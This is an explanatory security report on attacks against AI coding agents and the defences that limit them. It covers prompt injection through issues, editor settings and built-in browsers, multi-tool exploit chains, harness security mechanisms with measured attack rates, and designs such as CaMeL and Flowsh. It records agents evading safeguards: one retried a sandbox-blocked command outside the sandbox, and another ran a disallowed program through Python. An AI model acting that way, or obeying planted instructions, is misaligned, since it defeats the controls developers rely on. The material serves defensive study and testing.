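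In August 2025, GitHub added a partial protection that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). It could stop an agent from publishing a password, but salaries and travel plans don't look like credentials, so the same demonstration could still have leaked both.

Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also offers a rule that limits each session to one repository, which would have blocked this leak. Developers often have good reasons to work across two repositories, so Invariant Labs overstates the case when it claims the rule preserves "full functionality within authorized boundaries".

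### Edits that change the editor

An agent can also cause harm by changing a file that another program acts on. GitHub Copilot had a flaw of this kind in 2025 (CVE-2025-53773). It arose because a setting that turned off requests for confirmation was stored in a Visual Studio Code project settings file that Copilot could edit without asking. Text planted in the project could therefore lead Copilot to change the setting and then run commands without approval. Johann Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft in June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August.

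In December 2025, the researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a six-month investigation into AI coding tools. Many of its attacks used editor features that existed before AI agents, such as running a program named in a settings file or fetching internet content referenced in a project file. These features were less dangerous when only people edited the files.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*, every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable, including Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. Some of the flaws only leaked data, so an attacker could not necessarily run code in all of them.

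No single update fixes IDEsaster. Each vendor has to decide which files an agent can change without approval and which editor features should act on those changes. A reviewer therefore has to check each product's advisories, and should check again when the editor gains a feature that acts on project files.

### Browsers inside coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security disclosed flaws in the built-in browsers of five products. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, explains that an ordinary browser follows three rules: a page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows. The vendors had relaxed restrictions to make the browsers useful to agents,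 and each product broke one of these rules.

The table gives the status on 30 October, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*.

| Product | What a page could do | Date of report | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | Give the agent instructions that led it to run a command after one keypress | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October, with no advisory or version number |
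| GitHub Copilot | Show the user and the agent a false web address | None needed; GitHub fixed the flaw independently | Fixed in version 1.1.29 on 13 October |
| Codex | Read files anywhere on the computer, if the page was a local file | 27 July | Not fixed; OpenAI said that it was working on a solution |
| Visual Studio Code | The same | 10 September | Not fixed; Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | The same | 23 July | Unknown; Anthropic declined the report but accepted a similar one from another company |

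News reports counted two unfixed products, but there may have been three, because nobody had said whether Claude Desktop was fixed. The release notes for Visual Studio Code 1.144.0 and Codex 0.166.0, both from late October, didn't mention a fix. A reviewer should assume that the flaws remain in all three products until the vendors confirm they are fixed.

In the Cursor attack, several protections failed in turn. The browser let a web page put text directly into the agent's input. The agent then asked to run a command, which the developer could approve by pressing Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent tried again outside the sandbox, without any instruction on the page to do so. Testing the sandbox alone would have shown that it worked. The attack's success also depended on the model.

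The file-reading attacks relied on the developer's trust in the agent. In Forever Security's scenario, the developer asks the agent to set up an unfamiliar project, and the agent offers a link to a page in the project's folder. The developer has little reason to be suspicious because the link comes from the agent and not from the project's author.

Microsoft declined the report because developers first have to trust the project's folder. Forever Security's Gal Weizman told Zorz that everyone accepts the trust prompt because the tools are unusable otherwise. Microsoft has a point, since a trusted project can run code in other ways. But the bypass is still a security flaw, even if the user trusted the folder, because Visual Studio Code was meant to keep local pages within that folder and the limit didn't cover background scripts that a page could start.

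Cornelißen advises developers not to open unfamiliar local pages in the built-in browsers of the unfixed products. An ordinary browser restricts such pages much more.

### Tool combinations in 10,121 servers

Researchers found these cases by examining particular products. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for dangerous combinations automatically. Their November study looked for chains of tools within a single MCP server.

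In one example, a server has a tool that writes files and another that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones. The second tool checks the text of the command but not the contents of any file the command runs, so an attacker can use the first tool to write dangerous commands to a file and the second to run that file.

Ordinary program analysis misses this because it follows calls from one function to another, and neither tool calls the other. The model or the user chooses the order while the agent is working, and the data passes through a file. The researchers' program, SCAN-MCP, reconstructs these connections in five steps:

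1. It finds each tool and uses a language model to match the tool to the code behind it. It accepts a match only after checking it against the source. It then extracts that code and any of the project's own functions that the code calls.
2. A language model identifies each tool's sources, where outside data enters, and its sinks, where the tool does something potentially harmful, such as running a command.
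3. For every ordered pair of tools, a language model judges whether the first could pass data to the second or create a condition that the second needs.
4. Fixed rules select chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input, pass data at least once and end in a potentially harmful operation.
5. A language model writes a test for each chain and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file. The result counts as a report, and becomes a confirmed finding only if a person runs the test in an isolated machine and sees that effect.

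SCAN-MCP also uses this method, without the steps for pairs and chains, to look for flaws in single tools.

The researchers collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025. SCAN-MCP couldn't match 10.7% of the tools to their code and left them out. It produced 27,123 reports for the rest, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain. Nobody has confirmed most of these reports, so the figures aren't counts of vulnerabilities.

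To check the method, the researchers drew a stratified random sample of 100 servers and tested all 150 reports about them. They confirmed 124 (82.7%), including 19 of the 20 chains. Some of the other 26 may be real too, because the researchers lacked the accounts or services that some tests required. When they tried the last tool in each confirmed chain without the earlier ones, the predicted effect never occurred, which is good evidence that the combinations caused the harm.

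The 19 chains came from nine servers, which suggests that about 9% of the servers in the collection (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 16%) had a chain that SCAN-MCP could find and a person could confirm. The true share is probably higher because the program misses some chains. When the researchers turned off its filters, they confirmed eight more, for a total of 27, but had to check 96 chain reports to find them. The full version therefore missed at least about 30% of the real chains in the sample.

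The 19 out of 20 result is also less reassuring for large servers. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all chain reports but none of the 20 in the sample, so the study has no direct evidence of how accurate those reports are.

SCAN-MCP still did much better than the alternatives. Three existing scanners reported no chains on the same 100 servers. A language model that read the servers' code without SCAN-MCP's other steps reported eight, of which six were real.

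One confirmed chain used a popular browser-automation server. Its tools for opening a page, clicking and uploading a file could together send a private file to an attacker's website. The maintainers first said the report was out of scope, then about two weeks later fixed how the server handled uploads. As with GitHub's server, it was unclear who was responsible for a problem that no single tool caused.

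Zha and colleagues excluded chains that cross from one server to another, so their method wouldn't find the attack in which a malicious server's descriptions exposed messages from a WhatsApp server. It also wouldn't find an attack that passes through a hook or an editor. A reviewer still has to trace both kinds of attack by hand.

### Evidence for a link and evidence for a chain

A reviewer who draws enough arrows can connect almost anything to anything, so the evidence behind each path matters. Matsuoka grades evidence about attacks at four levels:

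| Level | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A | Researchers built the attack and measured it under controlled conditions |
| B | A real product or published file showed the behaviour, but without proof of malicious intent or of how common it is |
| C | Someone confirmed a malicious file, an attack or a compromise outside the laboratory |
| D | A hypothesis without a reproducible observation |

The grades apply to individual links, and strong evidence for every link isn't strong evidence for the whole chain. Suppose one company has suffered a malicious plugin update, another has lost credentials to a malicious hook, and a third has lost its backups to someone with stolen credentials. All three events would be level C. But an attack that runs from a plugin update to destroyed backups would reach level C only if someone observed the whole sequence in a single case. Until then, the evidence shows only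 that each part is feasible.

Success rates from separate experiments aren't enough to calculate how often a whole attack chain succeeds. If each of two links works in half of all runs, the chain could work in 0% to 50% of them, depending on how often both links work in the same run. Multiplying the rates to get 25% is correct only if the links are independent, and they often aren't. For example, a model that follows one planted instruction may be more likely to follow the next.

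By this standard, the GitHub MCP demonstration is better evidence than three separate experiments would have been, because a single run went from the public issue to the public pull request. It was a controlled demonstration, so it doesn't show that criminals have used the attack. SCAN-MCP's 19 confirmed chains also have evidence for the whole route, but most of its 8,422 chain reports are still hypotheses.

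### Cut sets

A cut set is a set of controls that together block every known path to a given harm. It is minimal if removing any one control would leave a path open.

Matsuoka applies this idea to a scenario in which a dormant instruction leads many agents to destroy data. Every version of the attack requires six conditions. The instruction has to exist, survive until someone needs it and respond to a trigger. The agents need the authority to act and a target within reach, and the victim's recovery has to fail. Reliably preventing any one of these conditions blocks the attack.

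If none of the six is certain, the defender can try to stop the attack from reaching many agents. There are three ways it could do so:

(*R* and *T*) or (*S* and *T*) or *P*

Here *R* is a compromised release that plants the instruction, *S* is later seeding through shared memory or configuration, *T* is a trigger sent to many agents, and *P* is agent-to-agent spread. Blocking *T* stops the two routes that need an outside trigger, but agents could still infect one another. The minimal cut sets are therefore {*T*, *P*} and {*R*, *S*, *P*}. A team that scans only new releases would block *R* and leave two of the three routes open.

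A control belongs in a cut set only if it blocks the arrow. Matsuoka warns that a list of permissions doesn't block it if the model itself interprets the list.

### Three paths through the booking example

The same method works for the booking website. Three known kinds of attack would take these paths:

| Path | Route | Published evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public issue → model → private repository → public post | The GitHub MCP demonstration |
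| B | Plugin update → hook → command | Tests of malicious plugin updates on seven harnesses |
| C | Repository text → model → editor setting → execution | CVE-2025-53773 and IDEsaster |

The evidence for all three comes from researchers' demonstrations. The altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace reached real users, but it didn't go through a plugin's hook, so it doesn't raise path B to level C.

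Path C also shows a gap in the inventory. The 13 components include the harness's settings file but not the editor's. The editor's file may not exist in the project until the agent creates it, so a list of existing files would miss it.

The developer is considering four controls:

1. **A narrower token.** The issue tracker's token covers only public repositories.
2. **Approval of changed hooks.** The harness won't run a new or altered hook until the developer has reviewed it. The review also covers the scripts that the hook runs.
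3. **Write-protected editor settings.** The agent can't create or change the files that control the editor.
4. **A container without credentials.** The harness, its plugin and the project are in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Nothing outside the container acts on files that the agent or its hooks have written. The agent can still use the issue tracker, because a program outside the container adds the token to its requests.

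| Control | Path A | Path B | Path C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Narrower token | Blocked | Open | Open |
| 2. Approval of changed hooks | Open | Blocked | Open |
| 3. Write-protected editor settings | Open | Open | Blocked |
| 4. Container without credentials | Open | Blocked | Blocked |

For paths B and C, "blocked" means the attacker can't run code with access to the developer's own files and credentials. A malicious hook could still run inside the container and damage the copy of the project there.

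The container does not block path A, because the private repositories are on the issue tracker's computers and the agent is allowed to request their contents. The developer can block all three paths only by using control 1 with either control 4 or both controls 2 and 3, so the minimal cut sets are {1, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. Even controls 2, 3 and 4 together would leave path A open.

The smaller set isn't necessarily easier to use. Control 4 depends on a strict condition, since editors, Git and build tools routinely act on project files. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the danger that a program outside the sandbox will read what the agent has written inside it. If the developer opens the container's folder in an editor on the laptop, a changed setting could take effect there and reopen path C. To prevent this, the developer would have to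 use an editor inside the container and review the agent's changes before anything outside uses them. The choice between the two sets also depends on how well each control works in practice and how much it slows work down.

Blocking connections to unknown network addresses could have stopped the leak through images in the Codex app, where the data went to the attacker's server, if the block covered the app's own requests. It doesn't stop path A, where the private data leaves through the issue tracker. The agent needs that address for its normal work, and the attacker can read the data in the public post.

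Both cut sets also cover only the three paths in the table. The developer's laptop has a copy of the booking website's code, and if that code is private, a hostile issue could lead the agent to post part of it without opening a private repository. A token limited to public repositories would still allow the post. To block this path, the developer could use a token that can't post at all, or check every post before it goes out.

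A project's configuration can also run code without involving the model or a hook. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let a malicious folder run code when someone opened it in Codex. Controls 1, 2 and 3 wouldn't stop this kind of attack, but the container would keep it away from the developer's credentials if Codex itself ran inside the container.

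## Choosing security settings and what they cost

Many of the controls that could go into a cut set are ordinary harness settings. A setting that blocks an attack may also block some of the developer's work. Slides from UT Austin divide agent permissions into two questions. One is what the agent can touch, which the operating system can limit even if the model makes a mistake. The other is when the agent must ask, which determines how many prompts the developer has to answer.

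### Ten mechanisms

Zhu and colleagues sorted the security features of 40 harnesses into ten mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it governs | When it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project trust | Settings, instructions and programs that come with a project | When the harness loads the project |
| Injection filtering | Suspicious instructions in files, web pages and tool results | When outside text reaches the harness |
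| Auto-approve | Whether the harness asks for confirmation | Before an action |
| Command allowlist | Commands that may run, or run without a prompt | Before a command |
| Command denylist | Commands that may not run | Before a command |
| Tool permissions | Which MCP servers and tools the agent may use | Before a tool call |
| Path restriction | Which files the agent may read or change | When something opens a file |
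| Network isolation | Which outside addresses the agent may contact | When something opens a connection |
| Read-only mode | Lasting changes of any kind | When something tries to make one |
| Audit logging | A record for later investigation | During and after an action |

Auto-approve differs from the other nine because it removes a check. One setting can also control several mechanisms. For example, Codex's workspace sandbox restricts both file changes and network access.

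Three language models and two researchers rated every combination of harness and mechanism, using documentation and any available source code through August 2026. They confirmed that 205 of the 400 combinations existed and 83 didn't. The other 112 remained unresolved.

Users have to switch on 109 of the 205 settings themselves, but 26 of those are auto-approve modes, which are safer off. Excluding auto-approve modes, 83 of 175 protections (47%) are off by default. Read-only mode is off by default in 30 of the 31 harnesses that have it, whereas tool permissions are on by default in 22 of 29. Only four harnesses had a confirmed injection filter.

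For closed-source products, 53% of the combinations were unresolved, compared with 16% for open-source ones. A team buying a closed-source product should ask the vendor which protections the product has and which are on by default.

### What happened when researchers switched them on

Zhu and colleagues then tested every mechanism except audit logging, which doesn't prevent anything by itself. They wrote or adapted 23 coding tasks and planted attacks that the agent could avoid while still finishing the work. They ran the tasks in Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, gptme and Qwen Code, usually with a mechanism off and then on, and left the other security settings unchanged. They ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times, for 2,500 runs in total.

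After each run, one set of automatic checks looked for the attack's effects, such as a deleted file or a secret that had reached the attacker's server. Another set checked the legitimate work. The percentages below are shares of these checks, not of runs. They cover only harnesses that allowed a comparison between off and on.

| Mechanism | Attack success when off | Attack success when on | Change in utility (percentage points) | Harnesses compared |
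| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-approve | 29.2% | 95.6% | +18.3 | 6 |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | −24.5 | 6 |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | −34.0 | 6 |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | −1.5 | 6 |
| Command denylist | 41.7% | 1.3% | +5.2 | 4 |
| Path restriction | 95.0% | 46.9% | +0.3 | 4 |
| Tool permissions | 82.2% | 54.2% | +0.5 | 6 |
| Project trust (project marked untrusted) | 75.3% | 40.3% | −20.0 | 5 |
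| Injection filtering | 26.7% | 23.3% | −1.9 | 1 |

All six harnesses used the model GLM-5.2, which makes them easier to compare. But Claude Code and Codex customers normally use other models, so their rates could be quite different.

#### Path restriction

The effect of path restriction varied so much among the four harnesses that the average doesn't describe any of them. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% in Codex CLI and from 90% to 0% in gptme, but it stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and barely changed in Qwen Code. Attacks succeeded 95% of the time in Gemini CLI and 90% of the time in GitHub Copilot, which both have restrictions that users can't turn off.

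The likely reason is that the restrictions cover different programs. The planted attacks got the agent to run helper programs that changed files outside the permitted folders. According to the University of Vermont, Claude Code's file rules apply to its built-in tools for reading and editing, while a separate sandbox covers shell commands and everything they start. A rule for the editing tool therefore wouldn't stop a script. Codex's restriction is a sandbox enforced by the operating system, so it covers scripts too. The experiment didn't test this explanation, which is inferred from the products' design.

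A Claude Code user should therefore turn on both controls. The sandbox alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't cover the built-in reading tool.

#### Command lists and tool permissions

Command allowlists have a similar gap. In one run, Qwen Code blocked an unauthorized checking program that wasn't on the list, but the agent then ran the same program through Python, which was allowed. The run passed every check of the legitimate work, and every attack check showed that the attack had succeeded. In another run, the agent finished the task without the program, so the task didn't require it. An allowlist that includes a general-purpose language such as Python offers little protection, but most software projects can't run their tests without such a language.

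The denylist result looks much better, but only one of its two tasks produced any successful attacks. In that task, planted text got the agent to copy a signing key into a report. Utility rose because blocking this also saved some reports that the key would have spoiled. A denylist only stops commands that someone thought of in advance. gptme has a built-in denylist that users can't turn off, but 24 of the 30 attack checks against it in the same task succeeded.

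Tool permissions worked well when the attack needed a forbidden tool. Across the two tasks of this kind, attack success fell from 83% to 8%. In the third task, false business records led the agent to misuse a database tool it was allowed to use, and attack success fell only from 82% to 77%. The permission system can't distinguish proper from harmful uses of an allowed tool.

#### Project trust and injection filtering

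Project trust reduced utility only in Gemini CLI, which refused to start in untrusted projects. The other four harnesses kept all their utility, while attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%. But in the task where the attack was in the project's instructions, every attack check in those four harnesses still succeeded after the researchers marked the project as untrusted. Refusing trust can stop a project's settings from taking effect, but it doesn't make the model ignore the project's text.

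gptme was the only environment where results could be compared with and without injection filtering. Its filter searches tool results for explicit injection phrases, but the planted attacks resembled ordinary work instructions. Attacks succeeded in 16 of 60 checks without the filter and 14 of 60 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

#### Where the lost utility went

Network isolation hardly affected the coding itself. Of the 162 additional failed checks, 161 involved work that needed the network, such as downloading a package. In one task, the download also triggered a program that sent data to the attacker, so blocking the package registry stopped both the download and the leak. Allowing access only to the registry might have stopped the leak without blocking the download.

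How much read-only mode lowers the share of passed checks also depends on the work. The share fell only from 54.2% to 50.0% in an audit of a bike-dispatch system, but from 82.3% to 24.5% in a task that required changes to a takeaway-ordering application. The 34-point average therefore overstates the loss for someone who only wants to understand a project and understates it for someone who wants to change it.

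### Why the results aren't a ranking

The attack success rates of 1.3% with a denylist and 50.0% with an allowlist don't show that a denylist is much safer, because Zhu and colleagues tested each mechanism on its own two to four tasks, with attacks suited to it. Before either mechanism was applied, attacks succeeded 98.1% of the time on the allowlist tasks and 41.7% on the denylist tasks, so the tasks weren't equally hard to defend. Read-only mode could not have lowered its rate by more than 8.3 points, because its tasks started at 8.3%.

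The harnesses also differ from row to row. To rank the mechanisms, researchers would have to test all of them on the same tasks, attacks and harnesses. They would also need to test combinations, because two mechanisms may block the same attacks, or each may block attacks the other misses.

The results are more useful for finding out how a mechanism fails. They show, for example, that a path restriction may not cover scripts and that a tool permission doesn't prevent misuse of the tool.

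### How much approval prompts help

In the auto-approve experiment, a second language model answered the approval requests when auto-approve was off. Its reviews protected some harnesses much more than others. In Gemini CLI, turning them off raised attack success from 3.3% to 100% and utility by only 2.3 points. In Qwen Code, the reviews stopped every attack but lowered utility by 44.6 points. In Codex, 81.7% of attacks succeeded even with reviews.

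A person might decide differently from that model, especially after many prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This suggests that approving becomes a habit, though it doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Even an attentive person can approve the wrong thing. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that some prompts named a harmless file while the edit went to a sensitive one.

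In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several paid plans. In this mode, an automatic check replaces most prompts. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That claim is plausible, but Rehberger's targeted attack shows that the check can fail. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, recommends using auto mode in an isolated environment and warns that the check may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear.

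Isolation also takes effort. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Configuring a sandbox is still a better use of most developers' time than answering permission prompts, because they do it only occasionally but see prompts all day.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Some researchers want to redesign agents so that untrusted text can inform an agent's work but can't control its actions. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one privileged and one quarantined.

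Suppose a developer asks an agent to find the latest version number in a library's release notes and put it in a settings file. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan from the user's request alone, before it sees any untrusted data. Here, the plan is to fetch the notes, extract the version number and write it to the file. A quarantined model with no tools reads the notes and returns the number. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before each tool call.

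If the release notes also contain an instruction to delete a folder, the instruction has no effect, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. The notes could still supply a false version number. The rules can limit the damage, for example by blocking the use of a value from an outside document as the recipient of a private file.

Papers disagree about how much performance an agent loses with CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest". But in *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. They had reduced the number of retries to save computation, and put CaMeL's completion rate without that change at about 35%.

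CaMeL is a poor fit for coding in particular. A developer can't plan a bug fix before anyone has seen the bug, and an agent has to revise its approach after each failed test. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) also points out that CaMeL's evaluation covered web and email agents rather than coding agents.

Newer designs try to keep the separation without a fixed plan.

#### Short hints

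Hu and colleagues planted attacks in the issue descriptions of 232 bug-fixing tasks. An undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the attacks. When the researchers completely separated the model that read the issue from the one that changed the code, no attack succeeded, but the agent fixed no bugs.

The paper's own design lets the reading model send hints of up to 100 characters to the acting model, and a detector screens each hint. With this design, the agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs and carried out none of the original attacks. A stronger attack, built with knowledge of the design, succeeded in 4.7% of tasks. The design costs about twice as much to run and has no formal guarantee. The acting model also reads the repository directly, so screening the hints wouldn't protect it from a poisoned README.

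#### Permissions fixed in advance

Bouras and colleagues set the agent's permissions in advance instead of its plan. Their program, CapScope, sends a model the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need, and the harness treats this prediction as an upper limit that later text can't raise. Each subagent gets only the permissions for its part of the task. One that runs the tests, for example, can't edit the source code, even if the test output contains instructions to do so.

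In 300 runs of five small Python repairs, planted attacks succeeded in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 with each of three simpler permission schemes. Agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with each of the others. But CapScope doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it legitimately has, and an allowed test command can still run hostile code from the project. Bouras and colleagues recommend a sandbox as well.

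#### Labels on data

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a November study from Microsoft, presents the most developed design for command-line work. Flowsh lets a command run in a sandbox, observes which files and websites it uses, and checks the effects before they leave the sandbox, instead of trying to predict them.

Every file and website has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read its contents. A command inherits the strictest combination of the labels on everything it opens. If a command opens one file that Ana and Ben may read and another that Ben and Carl may read, only Ben may read the result. The result is untrusted if any source is untrusted.

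Flowsh holds file changes in a separate layer until a command finishes, and checks network requests before sending them. In the tests, a command that had used untrusted data couldn't change protected files, such as Git hooks. A command that had used both untrusted and private data couldn't contact a server that wasn't allowed to read the private data. A person could approve an exception in either case.

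Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with three ordinary sandboxes, using GPT-6.2 Sol. They measured completion on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, but used a separate set of office and research tasks to measure attacks. For the attacks, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the planted text.

| Sandbox | Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed, without approvals | Successful attacks, without approvals |
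| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lax | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% | 100% |
| Standard | 64.4% | 10.0 | 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Strict | 1.9% | 0 | 2.2% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% | 0% |

The comparison of approvals is somewhat artificial because the sandboxes had to ask about every action they couldn't guarantee was safe, and the researchers assumed an approver who never made a mistake. Flowsh also took 17 to 34% longer than the lax sandbox.

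More importantly, the Terminal-Bench tests labelled the task files as trusted and public, so they resemble work on the developer's own open-source project. On office and research tasks that combined untrusted and private data, Flowsh completed 77.8% with approvals but 22.2% without them. An agent that reads public issues and has access to private code also combines untrusted and private data. The tests also labelled package registries as trusted, so a malicious package from a registry wouldn't have triggered a warning.

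CaMeL's idea therefore still looks sound, but its original form doesn't suit coding. Flowsh and CapScope are more promising, though both are research prototypes with short track records. For now, developers can copy part of the idea by deciding what a task needs before the agent reads anything, and by keeping strangers' text and private data in separate sessions.

### Settings for three kinds of work

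| | Reading unfamiliar code | Daily work on a trusted project | Unattended runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | Disposable container or virtual machine | Sandbox that also covers scripts | New container or virtual machine for each run |
| Project trust | Refuse | Accept after a review | Accept only for a reviewed commit |
| File changes | None | Project folder, except settings, hooks and editor files | The container's copy of the project |
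| Network | Model provider only | Model provider, package registry and a few other addresses | Only the addresses that the job needs |
| Credentials and tools | None that reach private data | Narrow tokens; ask before publishing anything | Short-lived tokens for one job |
| Approval | For anything beyond reading | For actions outside the sandbox | None, so the harness should refuse such actions |
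| Audit logging | On | On | On, with the log outside the container |

An injection filter can be on in all three cases if the harness has one, but the other settings shouldn't depend on it.

#### Reading unfamiliar code

Read-only mode is a good choice here because the developer doesn't need any changes, and the audit task suggests that it has little downside. The agent could still read a password and send it somewhere, so the container shouldn't hold any credentials, and the network should be closed except for the connection to the model.

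If the developer refuses to trust the project, many of its settings don't take effect. If the harness won't start without that trust, as with Gemini CLI, the developer can grant it inside the disposable container, where there is little to steal. The developer should still be somewhat suspicious of the agent's summary, because text in the project may have influenced it.

#### Daily work on a trusted project

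The booking website's developer currently approves every edit and command. It would be better to let the agent edit and test freely inside a sandbox and have it ask for approval only before acting outside it. The developer would then see fewer prompts, and each one would deserve attention. Publishing, posting comments, installing new dependencies and changing the harness's own settings should always require approval.

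The operating system has to enforce the sandbox, because an agent that can run tests can usually run any script. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox applies to every program that a command starts. Its network rules filter by domain name and don't inspect encrypted traffic, so allowing a site where anyone can post also allows data to leak through it. A short denylist is still useful for preventing accidents, such as deleting a database.

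None of this protects the private repositories that the issue tracker can reach. The developer also has to narrow the scope of the tracker's token, which appears in both cut sets for the booking example.

#### Unattended runs

In an unattended run, nobody can answer a permission prompt, so the environment has to limit the damage. Attacks succeeded 95.6% of the time under auto-approve, so a team should assume that planted text will work. Anthropic advises using Claude Code's no-prompt mode only in isolated environments such as containers or virtual machines. That mode also skips the prompts for changes to Git's and Claude Code's own folders. An organisation can disable it centrally for everyone who doesn't need it.

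Running the agent in a container doesn't remove the danger Fadilpašić described, that a program outside the container could act on the agent's files. The run should therefore end with a proposed change that a person reviews before anything outside the container opens or builds the project.

A run that reads public issues shouldn't have access to private code. If a job needs both, the team can split it into two runs. The first could sort the issues without any private access and return only an issue number and a category from a fixed list. A person could then decide which issues to pass to the second, which can read the private code.

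## Testing the environment and judging whether the review covered it

The settings chosen for the booking website help only if they work as described, and so far the developer has mostly assumed that they do. Testing can show whether some of them do. The developer also needs to know how much of the environment the tests covered, because a clean result is no evidence about untested parts.

### A grid of 52 cells

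One way to keep track is to turn the inventory into a grid. The 13 components are the rows, and four questions are the columns:

- **Origin and version:** Does the installed copy match a known version from the expected source?
- **Reach:** Is there evidence of what the component can reach, and is the developer willing to accept that?
- **Behaviour:** Has this version behaved acceptably in a test?
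- **Links:** Has the developer traced what it can influence, and does something block every dangerous path?

This gives 52 cells. The developer marks a cell "passed" if there is evidence for an acceptable answer, "failed" if there is evidence of a problem, and "unknown" otherwise. Zhu and colleagues also separated "unknown" from "absent" when they rated the security features of 40 harnesses, so a gap in the documentation didn't count as proof that a feature was missing. Reviewers are more likely to make the opposite mistake and pass a cell because they found no evidence of a problem.

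Suppose the developer starts with a skill scanner, which reports no problems in the three skills. At best, this fills three cells in the behaviour column and leaves 49 blank. Strictly, it fills none if the scanner reads the skills without running them. Such a scanner is also easy to evade. In *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026), a scanner that caught all 20 malicious skills in a test caught none of them after one round of rewording.

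The table shows a later stage of the review. The developer has compared the installed programs and the plugin with trusted copies, and has turned off the plugin's automatic updates. The documentation search now runs in a sandbox. In a test, it worked there and couldn't open a harmless file outside its folder. The developer has also test-run the release-checklist skill with a fake credential. The agent's own sandbox is on, but the developer hasn't tested it or narrowed the permissions on the issue tracker's token.

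| Component | Origin and version | Reach | Behaviour | Links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Model | Unknown | Passed | Unknown | Failed |
| 2. Harness | Passed | Passed | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3. Editor | Passed | Passed | Unknown | Unknown |
| 4. Editor extension | Passed | Passed | Unknown | Unknown |
| 5. Issue tracker | Unknown | Failed | Unknown | Failed |
| 6. Documentation search | Passed | Passed | Passed | Unknown |
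| 7. Plugin | Passed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 8. Style-check hook | Passed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 9. Release-checklist skill | Passed | Unknown | Passed | Unknown |
| 10. Test-writing skill | Passed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 11. Commit-message skill | Failed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 12. Instruction file | Passed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 13. Settings file | Passed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

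So far, 17 cells have passed, 4 have failed and 31 are unknown. The cells differ greatly in importance, so these totals aren't a score. The commit-message skill failed only because it has no version, which the developer can fix by saving its hash, while the issue tracker's failures could expose private code.

The grid is more useful for choosing the next test. One set of tests could fill all seven unknown cells in the reach column, because they all depend on the agent's sandbox. Those tests would also need to check whether hooks run inside the sandbox and whether the project's settings file can weaken it. The links column will take longer. SCAN-MCP, the program by Zha and colleagues, could help with the tools inside the documentation search, but not links between servers.

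### What ten earlier benchmarks cover

Published benchmarks can help with the behaviour column, but each covers only a small part of the environment. Zhu and colleagues compared ten earlier studies of coding agents, several of them already mentioned. Of the others, QueryIPI tests malicious tool descriptions, PoisonedSkills tests skill packages, RepoGuardBench tests hostile project files, and RedCode-Exec tests risky requests from the user.

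| Benchmark | Harnesses | Attack surfaces | Measures the legitimate task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIShellJack | 2 | Instructions and skills | No |
| QueryIPI | 5 | Tool interfaces | No |
| IssueTrojanBench | 3 | Repository; external services | No |
| Skill-Inject | 3 | Instructions and skills | Yes |
| PoisonedSkills | 4 | Instructions and skills | No |
| SkillHarm | 4 | Instructions and skills | Yes |
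| RepoGuardBench | 2 | Repository; instructions and skills | Yes |
| CodeIPI | 1 | Repository | Yes |
| RedCode-Exec | 3 | Direct user input | No |
| CapScope | 1 | Repository; instructions and skills; tool interfaces | Yes |

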